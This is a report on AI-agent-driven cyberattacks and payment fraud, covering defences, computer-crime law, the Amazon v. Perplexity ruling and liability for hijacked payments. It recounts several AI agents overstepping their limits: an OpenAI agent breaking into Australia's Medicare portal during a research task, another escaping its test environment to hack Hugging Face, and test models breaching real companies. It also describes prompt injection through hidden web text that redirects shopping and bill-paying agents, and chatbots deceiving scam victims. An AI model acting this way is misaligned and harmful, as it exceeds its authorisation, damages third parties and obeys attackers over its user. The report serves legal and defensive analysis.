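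### Repairing and separating systems

Having fewer systems that outsiders can reach is often the cheapest defence against a break-in. I4C tells financial firms to list every API they use for payments and switch off old, unused and test versions, according to Webindia123's *14C warns Banks, NBFCs of AI-powered Cyberattacks* (2026). IANS reports that the attackers in the Indian campaign got in through some test systems that were open to the internet. Staff may neglect a test system because it has no real customers, even when it stores a password that works elsewhere.

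Firms need to repair the remaining systems faster. In May, CERT-In (2026) warned in a guide to defending against AI-assisted attacks that AI reduces the time an attacker needs to find and exploit a weakness. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-accelerated cyber threats and related safeguards* (2026) explains that India's central bank had already written to every commercial bank about the same danger on 27 April, and that it sent a separate advisory to payment companies. The thefts that CERT-In described in October came months after these warnings, so the warnings were evidently not enough. A monthly schedule for installing updates is too slow once a working attack is public.

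Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that a second log-in step cut the risk of compromise by 98.6% for accounts with leaked passwords. But a program that connects with an API key or an access token doesn't have to complete that step, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used such secrets from Android apps. A stolen key does less damage if it expires quickly and opens only the one system the program needs.

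Separating systems and data limits what an intruder can reach from the first system they enter. I4C recommends reviewing each firm's network with this in mind, and CERT-In asks technology providers to keep their clients' systems apart. The Flemish municipalities' supplier had not separated one client's data from another's. If each municipality's files had needed a different key, the thief might have obtained only one municipality's records.

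An organisation can also avoid storing the data. Since 2019, the Reserve Bank of India has sought to stop anyone in the payment chain except the card's issuer from storing the real card number. A shop instead keeps a token, a substitute number that it can charge but that a thief can't use elsewhere. A payment gateway that stored only tokens would have had far fewer card numbers to lose in November. Tokens don't protect against a skimmer that copies card numbers at the checkout.

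### Noticing a theft in progress

Alerts on unusual data flows can catch an intruder who has passed every earlier control. Suppose an insurer's dashboard normally shows its staff a few hundred customer records a day. If it starts to copy whole tables at three in the morning, software can compare this with the usual pattern and cut the connection. The same software might interrupt a legitimate backup, so many firms prefer to send an alert and let a person decide. An agent that needs only a few hours may have finished before anyone responds, especially at a weekend.

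The Hacker News reports that CERT-In found AI-driven intrusions using valid log-ins and legitimate administrative functions, among other methods, so each action may look normal by itself. The agents also changed their scripts and methods after errors or blocked attempts, so a blocked attempt should prompt a review of everything else that account has done. The total amount of data leaving a system is usually harder to disguise than any single action, although a slow theft may stay within the normal range.

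I4C recommends exercises in which authorised testers attack at machine speed and measure how quickly the security team and the payment controls respond. If, for example, testers can reach the payout system in two hours but the team takes six to notice, the firm needs controls that act automatically.

### A purchase with a signed authorisation

At a checkout, the shop and the bank want to know who sent the agent and what that person allowed it to buy. Visa's protocol mainly helps with the first question. In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open specification that addresses the second. AP2 records the user's permission and its limits in signed documents called mandates, so they are no longer stated only in a conversation.

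Suppose again that a user wants a kettle for no more than £40. With AP2 as first published, and a shop that also accepts Visa's signatures, the purchase could go as follows:

1. The user tells the agent to buy one kettle for up to £40 and signs the instruction on their phone. AP2 calls this an intent mandate.
2. The agent opens the shop's website and presents its signature. The shop checks the public key and learns which company's agent has arrived.
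3. The agent chooses a kettle. The shop sends back a basket with the item, price and delivery details, and signs it.
4. If the user is available, they look at the basket and sign it too, which completes a cart mandate. If they are not, the agent presents the intent mandate, and the shop checks that the basket fits. A shop that is unsure can ask for the user's confirmation.
5. The agent pays with a token in place of the card number. A payment mandate informs the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether the user was present.
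6. The bank approves the payment, refuses it or asks the cardholder to confirm.

With mandates, the spending limit is no longer the only check on the gift card that a hidden instruction added to the order. A user who signs the basket can see the gift card in it. If the user is away, an honest shop can refuse the order because the mandate mentions only a kettle. The mandates also leave evidence for a later dispute, since the bank can see whether the user approved this basket or only a general instruction.

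A dishonest shop can sign a basket as easily as an honest one. Visa warns of fake shops that criminals design for shopping agents, with very low prices and sites that pass automated security checks. The agent pays with the user's saved details, and the criminals use those details for other purchases. Visa says its protocol includes timed challenges to prevent this theft of payment details. A token that works only at one shop and for a limited amount would also help. The criminals could still keep the payment and send nothing, but they couldn't use the card elsewhere.

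The signatures help only if the shop checks them, and a shop that hasn't adopted either protocol will see an ordinary card payment. Visa gives no figure for the fraud its protocol has prevented, but says it uses AI to block more than 500 fraudulent transactions a minute across its network, or about 720,000 a day. Without the number that get through, this figure is better evidence of how much fraud people attempt than of how well the blocking works.

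Older card controls can limit an agent's spending without a new protocol. Since 2020, Reserve Bank of India rules have let Indian cardholders switch their cards on and off and set their own transaction limits. Giving an agent a separate card with a £50 limit would cap the loss at any shop, including a fake one.

### Checking changes to a payee

A bank transfer involves no shop that could compare a basket with a mandate, so the company sending the money must itself check that the payee is correct. CERT-In's *Advisories* include a notice of 20 November, rated critical, on attackers who altered business records and then let the normal payment process run. The agency says organisations must verify the records behind a payment and the authority for it, as well as the payment request.

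Webindia123's *CERT-In flags unauthorised payments beyond financial sector* (2026) reports that CERT-In wants independent verification whenever somebody changes a payment instruction, a beneficiary or an approval arrangement. The check should use information from outside the system that may have been tampered with. In the earlier example, a thief replaced the bank account number of a company's furniture supplier. An employee who phones the supplier should take the phone number from the original contract, since the thief could have changed the one on file as well.

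Many companies rely on two managers to approve each large payment. This is useful against a dishonest or careless colleague, but CERT-In says that several approvals within the same provider's system may offer limited protection if an attacker has compromised that system. For example, if a thief puts their own account number beside the supplier's name on an order for 500,000 rupees of furniture, both managers check the same false record.

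The bank can independently check the payee's name against the name on the receiving account. I4C recommends verifying both names and accounts, and banks in Britain and the euro area already offer name checks on many transfers. This check would catch a mule account in a stranger's name. It may not catch one that a criminal has opened in a name close to the supplier's, and a company that often sees warnings about small spelling differences may get used to ignoring them.

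### Limits, delays and reconciliation

I4C also recommends daily limits, limits on each payment, and monitoring for unusually rapid payments. The "multi-crore" thefts cost individual victims at least 20 million rupees. With a daily limit of 5 million rupees, the smallest would have taken four days, making discovery much more likely. The firm needs both limits because a thief could get around a limit on single payments by sending many small transfers.

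The bank should enforce these limits, because an intruder who controls the lender's system may be able to raise any limit the lender sets there. A limit must also be high enough for the busiest legitimate day. A lender that pays out ten times as much before a festival as in an ordinary week needs either a loose limit or one that somebody adjusts regularly.

I4C also recommends that money not leave until all earlier steps are complete, including the identity check and the loan approval. This would stop a payment for a loan that doesn't exist, but not for a false loan that has passed every step, so I4C also asks banks to watch for sudden changes in the type of beneficiary, the volume of payments and their descriptions.

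Delaying a payment is the simplest way to gain time to stop it. The Reserve Bank of India says that instant payments leave limited scope to intervene and recover the money. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to four business days if they reasonably suspect fraud. A company could hold only the first payment after a change to a payee's account, because holding every payment would annoy borrowers who need their loan that afternoon. The hold should end during working hours. A 24-hour hold that starts on Friday evening would release the money on Saturday evening, when the attackers in the Indian campaign preferred to work.

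Reconciliation means comparing records kept by different people or organisations. A lender can check the bank's list of payments against its own list of approved loans, and a company can check its payments to suppliers against the suppliers' statements. CERT-In lists gaps in reconciliation among the weaknesses that attackers exploited. The comparison has to use the bank's records because the attackers deleted transaction records from victims' systems. A lender that reconciles every hour might find a theft while some of the money is still in the first mule account, whereas monthly reconciliation would mostly help with bookkeeping.

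CERT-In has not published any measured effect for these recommendations, such as a comparison of firms that followed them with firms that didn't. It also has not disclosed how much money the altered records cost. The case for independent checks is still strong, because the thieves it described succeeded by keeping one set of altered records internally consistent.

### Valid signatures on unwanted payments

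A signature proves which agent acted, or at least which company's key it used, but not that the user wanted the action. A hijacked agent still has its own key and the user's card. If the user has allowed it to spend £200 a month on household goods, an injected instruction to buy a £30 blender for a stranger may pass every signature and spending check. A narrower mandate, such as one to buy a single kettle, further limits what an attacker can buy, but the user has to write a new mandate for every purchase.

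A criminal who steals the user's phone or takes over their account with the agent's provider may be able to sign a new mandate. The records would then show that the user authorised the payment. Confirmation on a second device would help if the account were taken over, but not if the criminal had both devices.

Signed agents would solve part of the US banks' problem. The executive who couldn't tell agents apart would then know which company ran each one. But the bank would still have to find out whether the customer wanted a particular transfer, and it could do so only by asking the customer or by comparing the transfer with instructions the customer had given in advance.

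In some frauds described by the Reserve Bank of India, criminals deceive customers into starting and authenticating the transfer themselves. Two-step log-in and signed mandates don't help, because the customer has approved both the amount and the receiving account. Delaying the payment gives the victim time to reconsider or talk to someone. But Visa found a network of fraudulent websites whose AI chat agents posed as customer support and could discourage victims from contacting their banks. The agents kept people talking for days or weeks, longer than most banks would hold a payment.

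## Criminal law and unauthorised access

Almost everything that thieves did with AI agents in 2025 and 2026 was already a crime. The main computer-crime laws predate AI agents but apply to anyone who uses software to break into a system, whether that software is a fixed script or a language model. They apply less clearly when a customer gives an agent access to an account and the website's owner forbids it. If an agent breaks into a system without being told to, there may be no offender.

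### Offences at each stage

A single theft usually involves several offences. The table lists the main ones in two legal systems, with the usual maximum prison sentence for a first offence.

| Stage | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a system | Unauthorised access that obtains information: 1 year, or 5 if done for financial gain | Unauthorised access: 2 years, or 5 with intent to commit a further serious offence |
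| Taking data | Part of the access offence | Not theft; obtaining personal data without the holder's consent carries a fine |
| Threatening to publish data | Extortion under computer-crime law: 5 years | Blackmail: 14 years |
| Using stolen cards or diverting payments | Wire fraud: 20 years, or 30 if it affects a bank | Fraud: 10 years |
| Moving the proceeds | Money laundering: 20 years | Money laundering: 14 years |

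The later stages of these crimes carry the longest sentences, so a prosecutor who can trace the money will usually want to charge fraud or money laundering as well as unauthorised access.

Copying a database is not theft in English law because the courts do not treat information as property. In 1979 they acquitted a student of stealing the information in an exam paper that the student had obtained before the exam and meant to return. Prosecutors therefore concentrate on how someone gained access to the records and what they did with them.

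Fraud was once hard to charge in England when the false statement was made to a machine, because courts doubted that a machine could be deceived. The Fraud Act 2006 settled this by covering false statements submitted to a system designed to respond to them, with or without human involvement. A thief who sends a false invoice to a company's AI payment agent is therefore in much the same legal position as one who lies to a clerk.

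### The main laws and treaties

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, is still the main federal law against hacking. It prohibits intentionally accessing a "protected computer" without authorisation or beyond what the authorisation allows. In practice, this covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Victims can also sue under the Act, but a company that does so must show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

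Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which is still in force, a person commits the basic offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access that they know is unauthorised. Good motives are no defence, so a researcher who tests a server without the owner's permission can break the Act. In December 2025 ministers said they wanted to add a defence for security researchers.

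EU Directive 2013/40 sets minimum rules that every member state except Denmark had to put into national law by September 2015. States must criminalise intentional access without right when the intruder gets past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Prosecutors charge people under national laws, which can go further than the directive.

The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty in force since 2004, has about 80 parties, including the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan. Parties must criminalise illegal access and computer fraud, and help one another obtain electronic evidence. China, India and Russia have not joined.

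The UN Cybercrime Convention is meant to reach further. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and about 70 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including China, Russia and Britain but not the United States. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, but by early 2026 very few states had ratified it. The convention requires states to share evidence about any crime that carries at least four years in prison. Human rights organisations fear that governments will use this requirement to pursue their critics abroad.

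### People who direct agents

None of these texts has a special rule for AI agents, and none is needed to cover an ordinary thief who uses one. Under the British Act, an offender's intent need not be directed at any particular computer or data, so BabidiGhost, whose agent tried 19,979 dashboards, could be guilty without knowing which ones it would get into. The same applies to the attacker who set agents on 292 targets and then sent no further instructions, because setting them to work was the criminal act.

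Under the long-standing innocent agent principle, which Krook applies to AI, a thief who sends an unsuspecting child to fetch a stranger's bag is guilty of the theft instead of the child. US federal law similarly punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they had done it themselves. It is even easier to treat an AI agent as the thief's instrument, because it is not a legal person.

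An agent can make guilt easier to prove. BabidiGhost's 1,801 typed orders record what the operator wanted each day. The 2025 extortionist falsely told Claude that the victims had agreed to security testing, which suggests the extortionist knew they had not.

It is harder to decide who is guilty when an agent hires people. Krook calls these people "taskers" and describes RentAHuman, a website where agents can pay them for physical jobs. In February 2026, one agent posted a request for somebody to bring its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. The job could as easily have been to collect a parcel bought with a stolen card. A tasker who knows that the goods are stolen is guilty like any other accomplice, but one who does not know lacks criminal intent. For money laundering, the only state of mind English law requires is knowing or suspecting that the money came from crime. Somebody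 who lends a bank account to an anonymous employer and suspects this can therefore be guilty, even if the employer is software.

### When scraping is unauthorised

In the United States, whether scraping counts as unauthorised access depends mainly on whether the scraper had to get past a barrier. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when he took money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the decision means that a person exceeds authorised access by entering off-limits parts of a computer, such as restricted files, but not by using permitted information for a bad purpose. The Court compared this test to a gate that is either up or down.

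The next year the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this approach to hiQ Labs, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles. Anyone could see those profiles without logging in, so there was no gate, and the court thought hiQ was unlikely to have accessed them without authorisation. LinkedIn still won the dispute. The trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

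On this reasoning, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate probably did not commit unauthorised access by downloading 1.8 million Android apps. The crime would have begun when the affiliate's system tried the keys it had found in the apps' code, because those keys opened systems that were closed to the public.

The French-speaking hacktivist who took 140,000 records from a campaign platform presents a harder case, because the platform had left its search function exposed by mistake. American courts faced a similar question after two men collected about 114,000 iPad owners' email addresses in 2010 by repeatedly querying an AT&T web page that required no password. One of them received a 41-month sentence. An appeals court overturned his conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so it did not decide whether the access was unauthorised.

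French courts have been stricter. In 2015 the country's highest court upheld the conviction of a blogger who had found a health agency's internal documents through a search engine and downloaded them. He had noticed that the site's home page required a log-in, so he knew he was not supposed to be there, but he stayed on the site and was fined €3,000. Liability under English law also depends on what the owner permitted and what the visitor knew. The operator of an agent that queries an exposed database could therefore be committing a crime in France or England, whereas in California the operator's liability would be open to argument.

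### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity went ahead anyway and declined to have the agent identify itself, a step that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. The case seemed likely to settle whether the customers' permission was enough to authorise the agent's access when Amazon had refused it.

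The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, sided with Amazon. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook through users' accounts, with the users' consent, after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on 9 March Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation, barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon and ordered the company to destroy the data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit suspended her order during the appeal.

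On 4 August it threw the order out. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that this was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The judges asked who had entered Amazon's computers, and answered by looking at how Comet works:

1. The customer asks the agent to find a product.
2. The agent takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
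3. Those servers send back instructions for moving around the site.
4. The customer's own browser requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read that word to mean a person. The agent was "a tool, not a person", so the customer was the one accessing Amazon. The California claim failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals, and invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

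Amazon asked for a rehearing. According to MLex (2026), it argued that the decision weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive" agents entering their secure systems. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The case continues before the trial court.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. According to Ana Maria Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon says the activity of Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the judges. Evidence that those servers had contacted Amazon directly would undermine the main ground of the August ruling. Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, and told its users that an unauthorised agent breaches the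 store's conditions of use. Both moves rely more on contract law than on hacking law.

The Ninth Circuit has not decided whether a customer's permission is enough when the site forbids the agent. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges did not need to consider authorisation once they had found no access by Perplexity. They also did not decide whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as accessing the site. The court did not consider a separate fraud provision of the CFAA because Amazon had not pressed it on appeal, according to the legal-services company HaystackID.

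*Power Ventures* remains a problem for agents whose traffic does not pass through the user's own computer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that these agents carry more legal risk. An agent that runs on its developer's servers and logs in from there resembles Power Ventures much more closely than Comet does. Liability therefore depends on which machine requests the page, which a developer can change and most customers will never notice.

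Shoppers may also face legal risk, because a footnote in the ruling says that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users. Goldman sees no easy answer, because people should not have to research their legal position before every visit to a website, but Amazon had made its wishes clear and site owners need some power to keep out attackers. A criminal case against someone for shopping through Comet seems very unlikely, given what the judges said about shoppers.

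Thieves gain little from the ruling. If the agent is a tool, a thief who sends it into an account with a stolen password is the person accessing that account. A hijacked agent is a harder case, because the victim's browser logs in to the victim's own account and the attacker's computer may never contact the bank. A prosecutor would probably charge fraud, which does not depend on who entered the account.

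### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It was carrying out a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Portal. Medicare manages medical data for more than 27 million people (*An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?*, VicNews, 2026). This portal was for statistics, though, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor.

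The Australian public learned of the breach in September. Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, describes officials as furious that OpenAI had taken months to tell them. But emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays in Canberra too.

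The case would be fairly simple if a person had done the same thing deliberately. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to access restricted data without authorisation, and it can apply to people abroad if the result occurs in Australia. A person "causes" the access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, which might well describe whoever started the agent. But the offender must also intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, and someone who asked for health research with no idea that the agent would break in meets neither requirement.

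Australia's Criminal Code has unusually broad grounds for attributing intent to a company. A court can do so if the company's culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or if the company failed to maintain a culture of obeying the law, so OpenAI's safety practices could be relevant. However, the code also requires an employee, agent or officer of the company to have carried out the physical act, and "agent" here normally means a person. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court either that software can be an agent or that an employee's decision to run it was the physical act.

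American companies have had similar accidents. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its records and found that its models had breached three companies during security tests. Some of the models had been told in their prompts that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error had left them connected to real systems.

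Mike Masnick reports that commentators generally think neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is likely to face charges, because the CFAA requires intentional access and no person decided to break in. People who disagree point to Robert Morris, a student who was convicted after he released a self-copying program in 1988 that disabled much of the early internet, even though he had not meant to cause the damage. The appeals court held that the law required intent to enter other people's computers, which Morris had. The comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have wanted an agent to enter anyone else's system.

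### Intent, recklessness and the responsibility gap

Masnick also objects to calling these agents "rogue", because they had been asked to reach a goal by any means necessary and were trying to do so. An instruction like that can affect the user's guilt. Suppose a market researcher tells an agent to get a competitor's sales figures "whatever it takes". If the researcher has already watched it break into two other companies for the same purpose, a jury could reasonably infer that the researcher intended the third break-in. In English and Australian law, people can intend a result they do not particularly want if they know it is practically certain to follow.

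If the researcher knows only that the agent occasionally does such things, the relevant mental state is recklessness, which means consciously taking an unreasonable risk. Recklessness is generally not enough for unauthorised access. The CFAA punishes reckless damage, but only after intentional access, and the British Act punishes it only if the person knows that their act is unauthorised. A developer whose agents have already broken in several times can hardly call the next break-in unforeseeable, though it may still be far from practically certain on any given task.

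Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. The developer and the user may both be unable to predict what the agent will do, and the agent is not a legal person and has no guilty mind. Krook compares this with the "many hands" problem in companies, where so many people contribute to a bad outcome that none of them is clearly to blame.

An English case involving a simple chatbot shows the gap in criminal liability. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. A chatbot on the Replika app had called his plan wise and assured him he could carry it out. The judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. Krook argues that a human who had written those messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since very little encouragement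 is enough in English courts.

Krook proposes new offences to fill the gap. Users and taskers would be strictly liable (liable without proof of intent) for risks that are common knowledge. Knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards would be a separate crime. Developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks, and would have duties in how they run their companies. Krook also considers making agents themselves criminally responsible but finds this impractical.

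Strict liability for users would close the gap, but it might punish the person whose agent was hijacked along with the attacker, since by 2026 it is arguably common knowledge that hidden text can hijack an agent. An offence of bypassing safeguards is easier to justify, because it punishes something a person chose to do. It would need an exception for security researchers, who jailbreak models to find their weaknesses, and legislators would have to decide whether modifying an open-weight model counts. For developers, compensation claims and regulatory duties may work better than criminal law, because many such claims and duties do not require proof of intent.

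### Arrests and evidence

No arrests are publicly known in the BabidiGhost case, the two large card thefts or the Indian campaign. Existing prosecutions mostly involve people who asked a chatbot for help with code. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a man a suspended sentence for creating malicious software with generative AI. In February 2025 Japanese police arrested three teenagers who had allegedly used ChatGPT to improve a program that logged in to a mobile phone company with stolen passwords and opened phone lines to sell. The charges were ordinary, and presumably would be for somebody who used an agent too.

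Finding that person is harder. The internet address of BabidiGhost's first server belonged to another victim, and a stolen API key leads to the customer it was stolen from. An operator's language is only weak evidence of where they live.

An AI company's records can connect prompts with an account, a payment and a log-in address. If the model runs on the criminal's own computer, the police may have to seize the machine to read the prompts. The agent's logs also need checking in court, because agents sometimes invent results. If a security company copied the files from an exposed server, a defence lawyer will want to know how the company copied them and who else could have altered them.

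BabidiGhost's known victims were in at least ten countries. A police force that needs records from abroad traditionally sends a formal request through both governments, which can take months, while a hosting company may delete its logs within weeks. Under the Budapest Convention, a country preparing such a request can ask the other to preserve the data for at least 60 days. Indian investigators can't rely on that procedure, because India is not a party to the convention. Even after identifying a suspect, investigators may be unable to have them extradited. France, for instance, does not extradite its own citizens to countries outside the EU, although it can try them at home.

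Since 18 August 2026, EU rules have allowed authorities in most member states to directly order a service provider in another member state to produce electronic evidence. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. The rules cover companies that store data for their users, but whether they cover a particular AI service may depend on how it works. Some of the agents' break-ins took less than eight hours, so these orders are more likely to help identify a thief than to stop a theft in progress.

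## Who must act and who bears the loss

Police have publicly identified very few of the people behind these thefts, so victims usually have to seek their money from somebody else. A bank may have to refund a payment, a shop may lose goods it has already sent, and a company that stored the stolen records may owe compensation. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling disputed payments, says that as of November 2026 no law in force in the US, EU or UK was written for purchases by agents. Who pays therefore depends on older rules, many of which are based on what a person agreed to.

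### Deadlines for reporting a breach

A company that loses personal data is a victim, but it also has duties to the people in its records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to protect personal data and report most breaches. Two other EU laws set tighter reporting deadlines, NIS2 for essential services such as energy and hospitals, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for finance. In India, CERT-In's 2022 directions apply to almost every organisation.

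| Rule | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach | Further details as they emerge |
| NIS2 | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident | Fuller report within 72 hours of becoming aware, final report a month after that |
| DORA | Within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Update within 72 hours of the first report, final report a month after the update |
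| CERT-In directions | Within 6 hours of noticing the incident or hearing of it | Information that CERT-In requests |

Under the GDPR, a company doesn't have to tell the regulator about a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the company must also tell them without undue delay. Failing to secure data or report a breach can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A European Commission proposal from November 2025 would extend the deadline for reporting to the regulator from 72 hours to 96 and require reports only for high-risk breaches. From May 2027, under a timetable set in November 2025, India's new data protection rules will add a duty to inform the people affected by a breach.

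When a supplier loses the data, as in Flanders, it must tell its customers, in this case municipalities, without undue delay. Once a municipality learns that the breach involved its residents' records, it has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. Investigators identified the affected municipalities in batches, so their deadlines could fall on different days.

An agent that needs only a few hours will often finish before any of these deadlines expires. A quick report is then more useful to the next target than to the first victim, because the same agent may be trying the same flaw elsewhere. The deadlines also don't help when nobody notices the theft, although a company that has no way to detect theft may already be breaching its duty to secure the data.

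### Whether an agent changes the standard of care

None of these laws sets a separate standard for attacks by AI agents. The GDPR requires organisations to have security that suits the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. In a December 2023 ruling on the hacking of Bulgaria's tax authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation must prove it was adequate. It also held that a person's fear that criminals will misuse their data can be grounds for compensation.

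The same wording can require more as attacks improve. Muncaster reports that, after the Spanish breach, the data protection agency's president said organisations must include AI-driven attacks in their risk analyses and review how quickly they respond. The agency added that "the same fundamentals will continue to be crucial", among them collecting less data, limiting access and controlling suppliers. In 2022, a company might have persuaded a regulator that taking a month to install an urgent update was reasonable. That would be harder now that CERT-In and others have warned that attackers need only hours.

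Most of the known victims would gain little by blaming AI. An easily guessed administrator password was inadequate against human intruders too. A company has a better defence if an agent found a flaw nobody knew about and the company limited what the intruder could reach.

### A hijacked transfer of 2,000

Suppose a customer gives an AI agent their bank log-in and access to their text messages so that it can pay household bills. While the agent is looking up the electricity bill, hidden text on a web page hijacks it. The agent orders a transfer of 2,000 in the local currency to a stranger, reads the bank's one-time code from the customer's messages and completes the payment. The customer notices the next morning and calls the bank.

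The table shows how much of the 2,000 the customer would lose if the money can't be recovered from the thief.

| | If the payment counts as authorised | If it counts as unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $2,000 | At most $50 |
| European Union | €2,000 | At most €50, or €2,000 if the customer was grossly negligent |
| United Kingdom | £2,000, or at most £100 if the rule on reimbursing scam victims applies | At most £35, or £2,000 if the customer was grossly negligent |

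No court in any of the three is known to have decided a case like this.

### The transfer under US law

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers against unauthorised transfers. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* identifies a gap in the definition of an unauthorised transfer, which covers a transfer initiated by a "person" other than the consumer. An AI agent isn't a person, so a court would first have to decide who initiated the payment, and it could plausibly give any of three answers.

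1. **The customer.** If the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit said of Comet in a case under a different law, then the customer made the transfer and bears the loss.
2. **The company that runs the agent.** Regulation E generally treats a transfer as authorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means to use the account. The official commentary applies this even to a relative who takes more than the customer allowed.
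3. **The attacker.** The customer never gave the attacker access to the account, so the transfer is unauthorised and the bank must refund it.

The second answer is close to the view in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, that the law presumes a transfer is authorised if the customer gave the agent credentials, even if the agent exceeds its instructions. That reading is bad for the customer in this example, but Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that consumers' use of agents could dramatically increase banks' liability under the same rules. The customer's best argument is that Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief obtained the means of access by fraud. Here the attacker used fraud to control the agent, but never obtained the password.

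If a payment counts as unauthorised, Regulation E doesn't let the bank charge customers more because they were negligent, even if they wrote a PIN on the card. However, the $50 limit on a customer's loss can rise to $500 if they wait more than two business days to report a lost or stolen means of access, and thefts that continue more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement can cost them more. A customer who tells the bank that an agent no longer has permission is also protected against the agent's later transfers.

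Businesses have less protection. A company whose agent pays a false supplier will usually bear the loss if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the company and bank had agreed on.

### The transfer under EU law

Under the second Payment Services Directive (European Union, 2025, consolidated text), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The customer in the example consented to paying an electricity company, not a stranger, which favours treating the transfer as unauthorised. The bank would reply that the log-in and one-time code were the agreed form of consent, and that it received both.

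Under the directive, the bank bears the burden of proof, and a record of the log-in and code may not be enough to meet it. *Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, an academic article on scams in which victims make the payment themselves, found that member states' courts differ on where to draw the line between authorised and unauthorised payments.

In the EU, the bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. It can refuse if the customer failed, through gross negligence, to take reasonable steps to keep their log-in details safe. The bank would probably argue that giving software those details and access to one-time codes is gross negligence. An EU customer can therefore establish that they did not consent to the payment and still be refused a refund, whereas in the United States the whole dispute is about whether the software had authority to make the payment.

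The customer would be in a stronger position if the agent's operator were licensed under EU law as a payment initiation service, which may start payments from a customer's account. Customers have a right to use such services. The operator may not change the amount or the payee. If it is responsible for an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the operator.

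A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of this. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, but the European Parliament still had to vote. According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so even if it enters into force early in 2027, customers will have to wait until late 2028 for most of the new rules.

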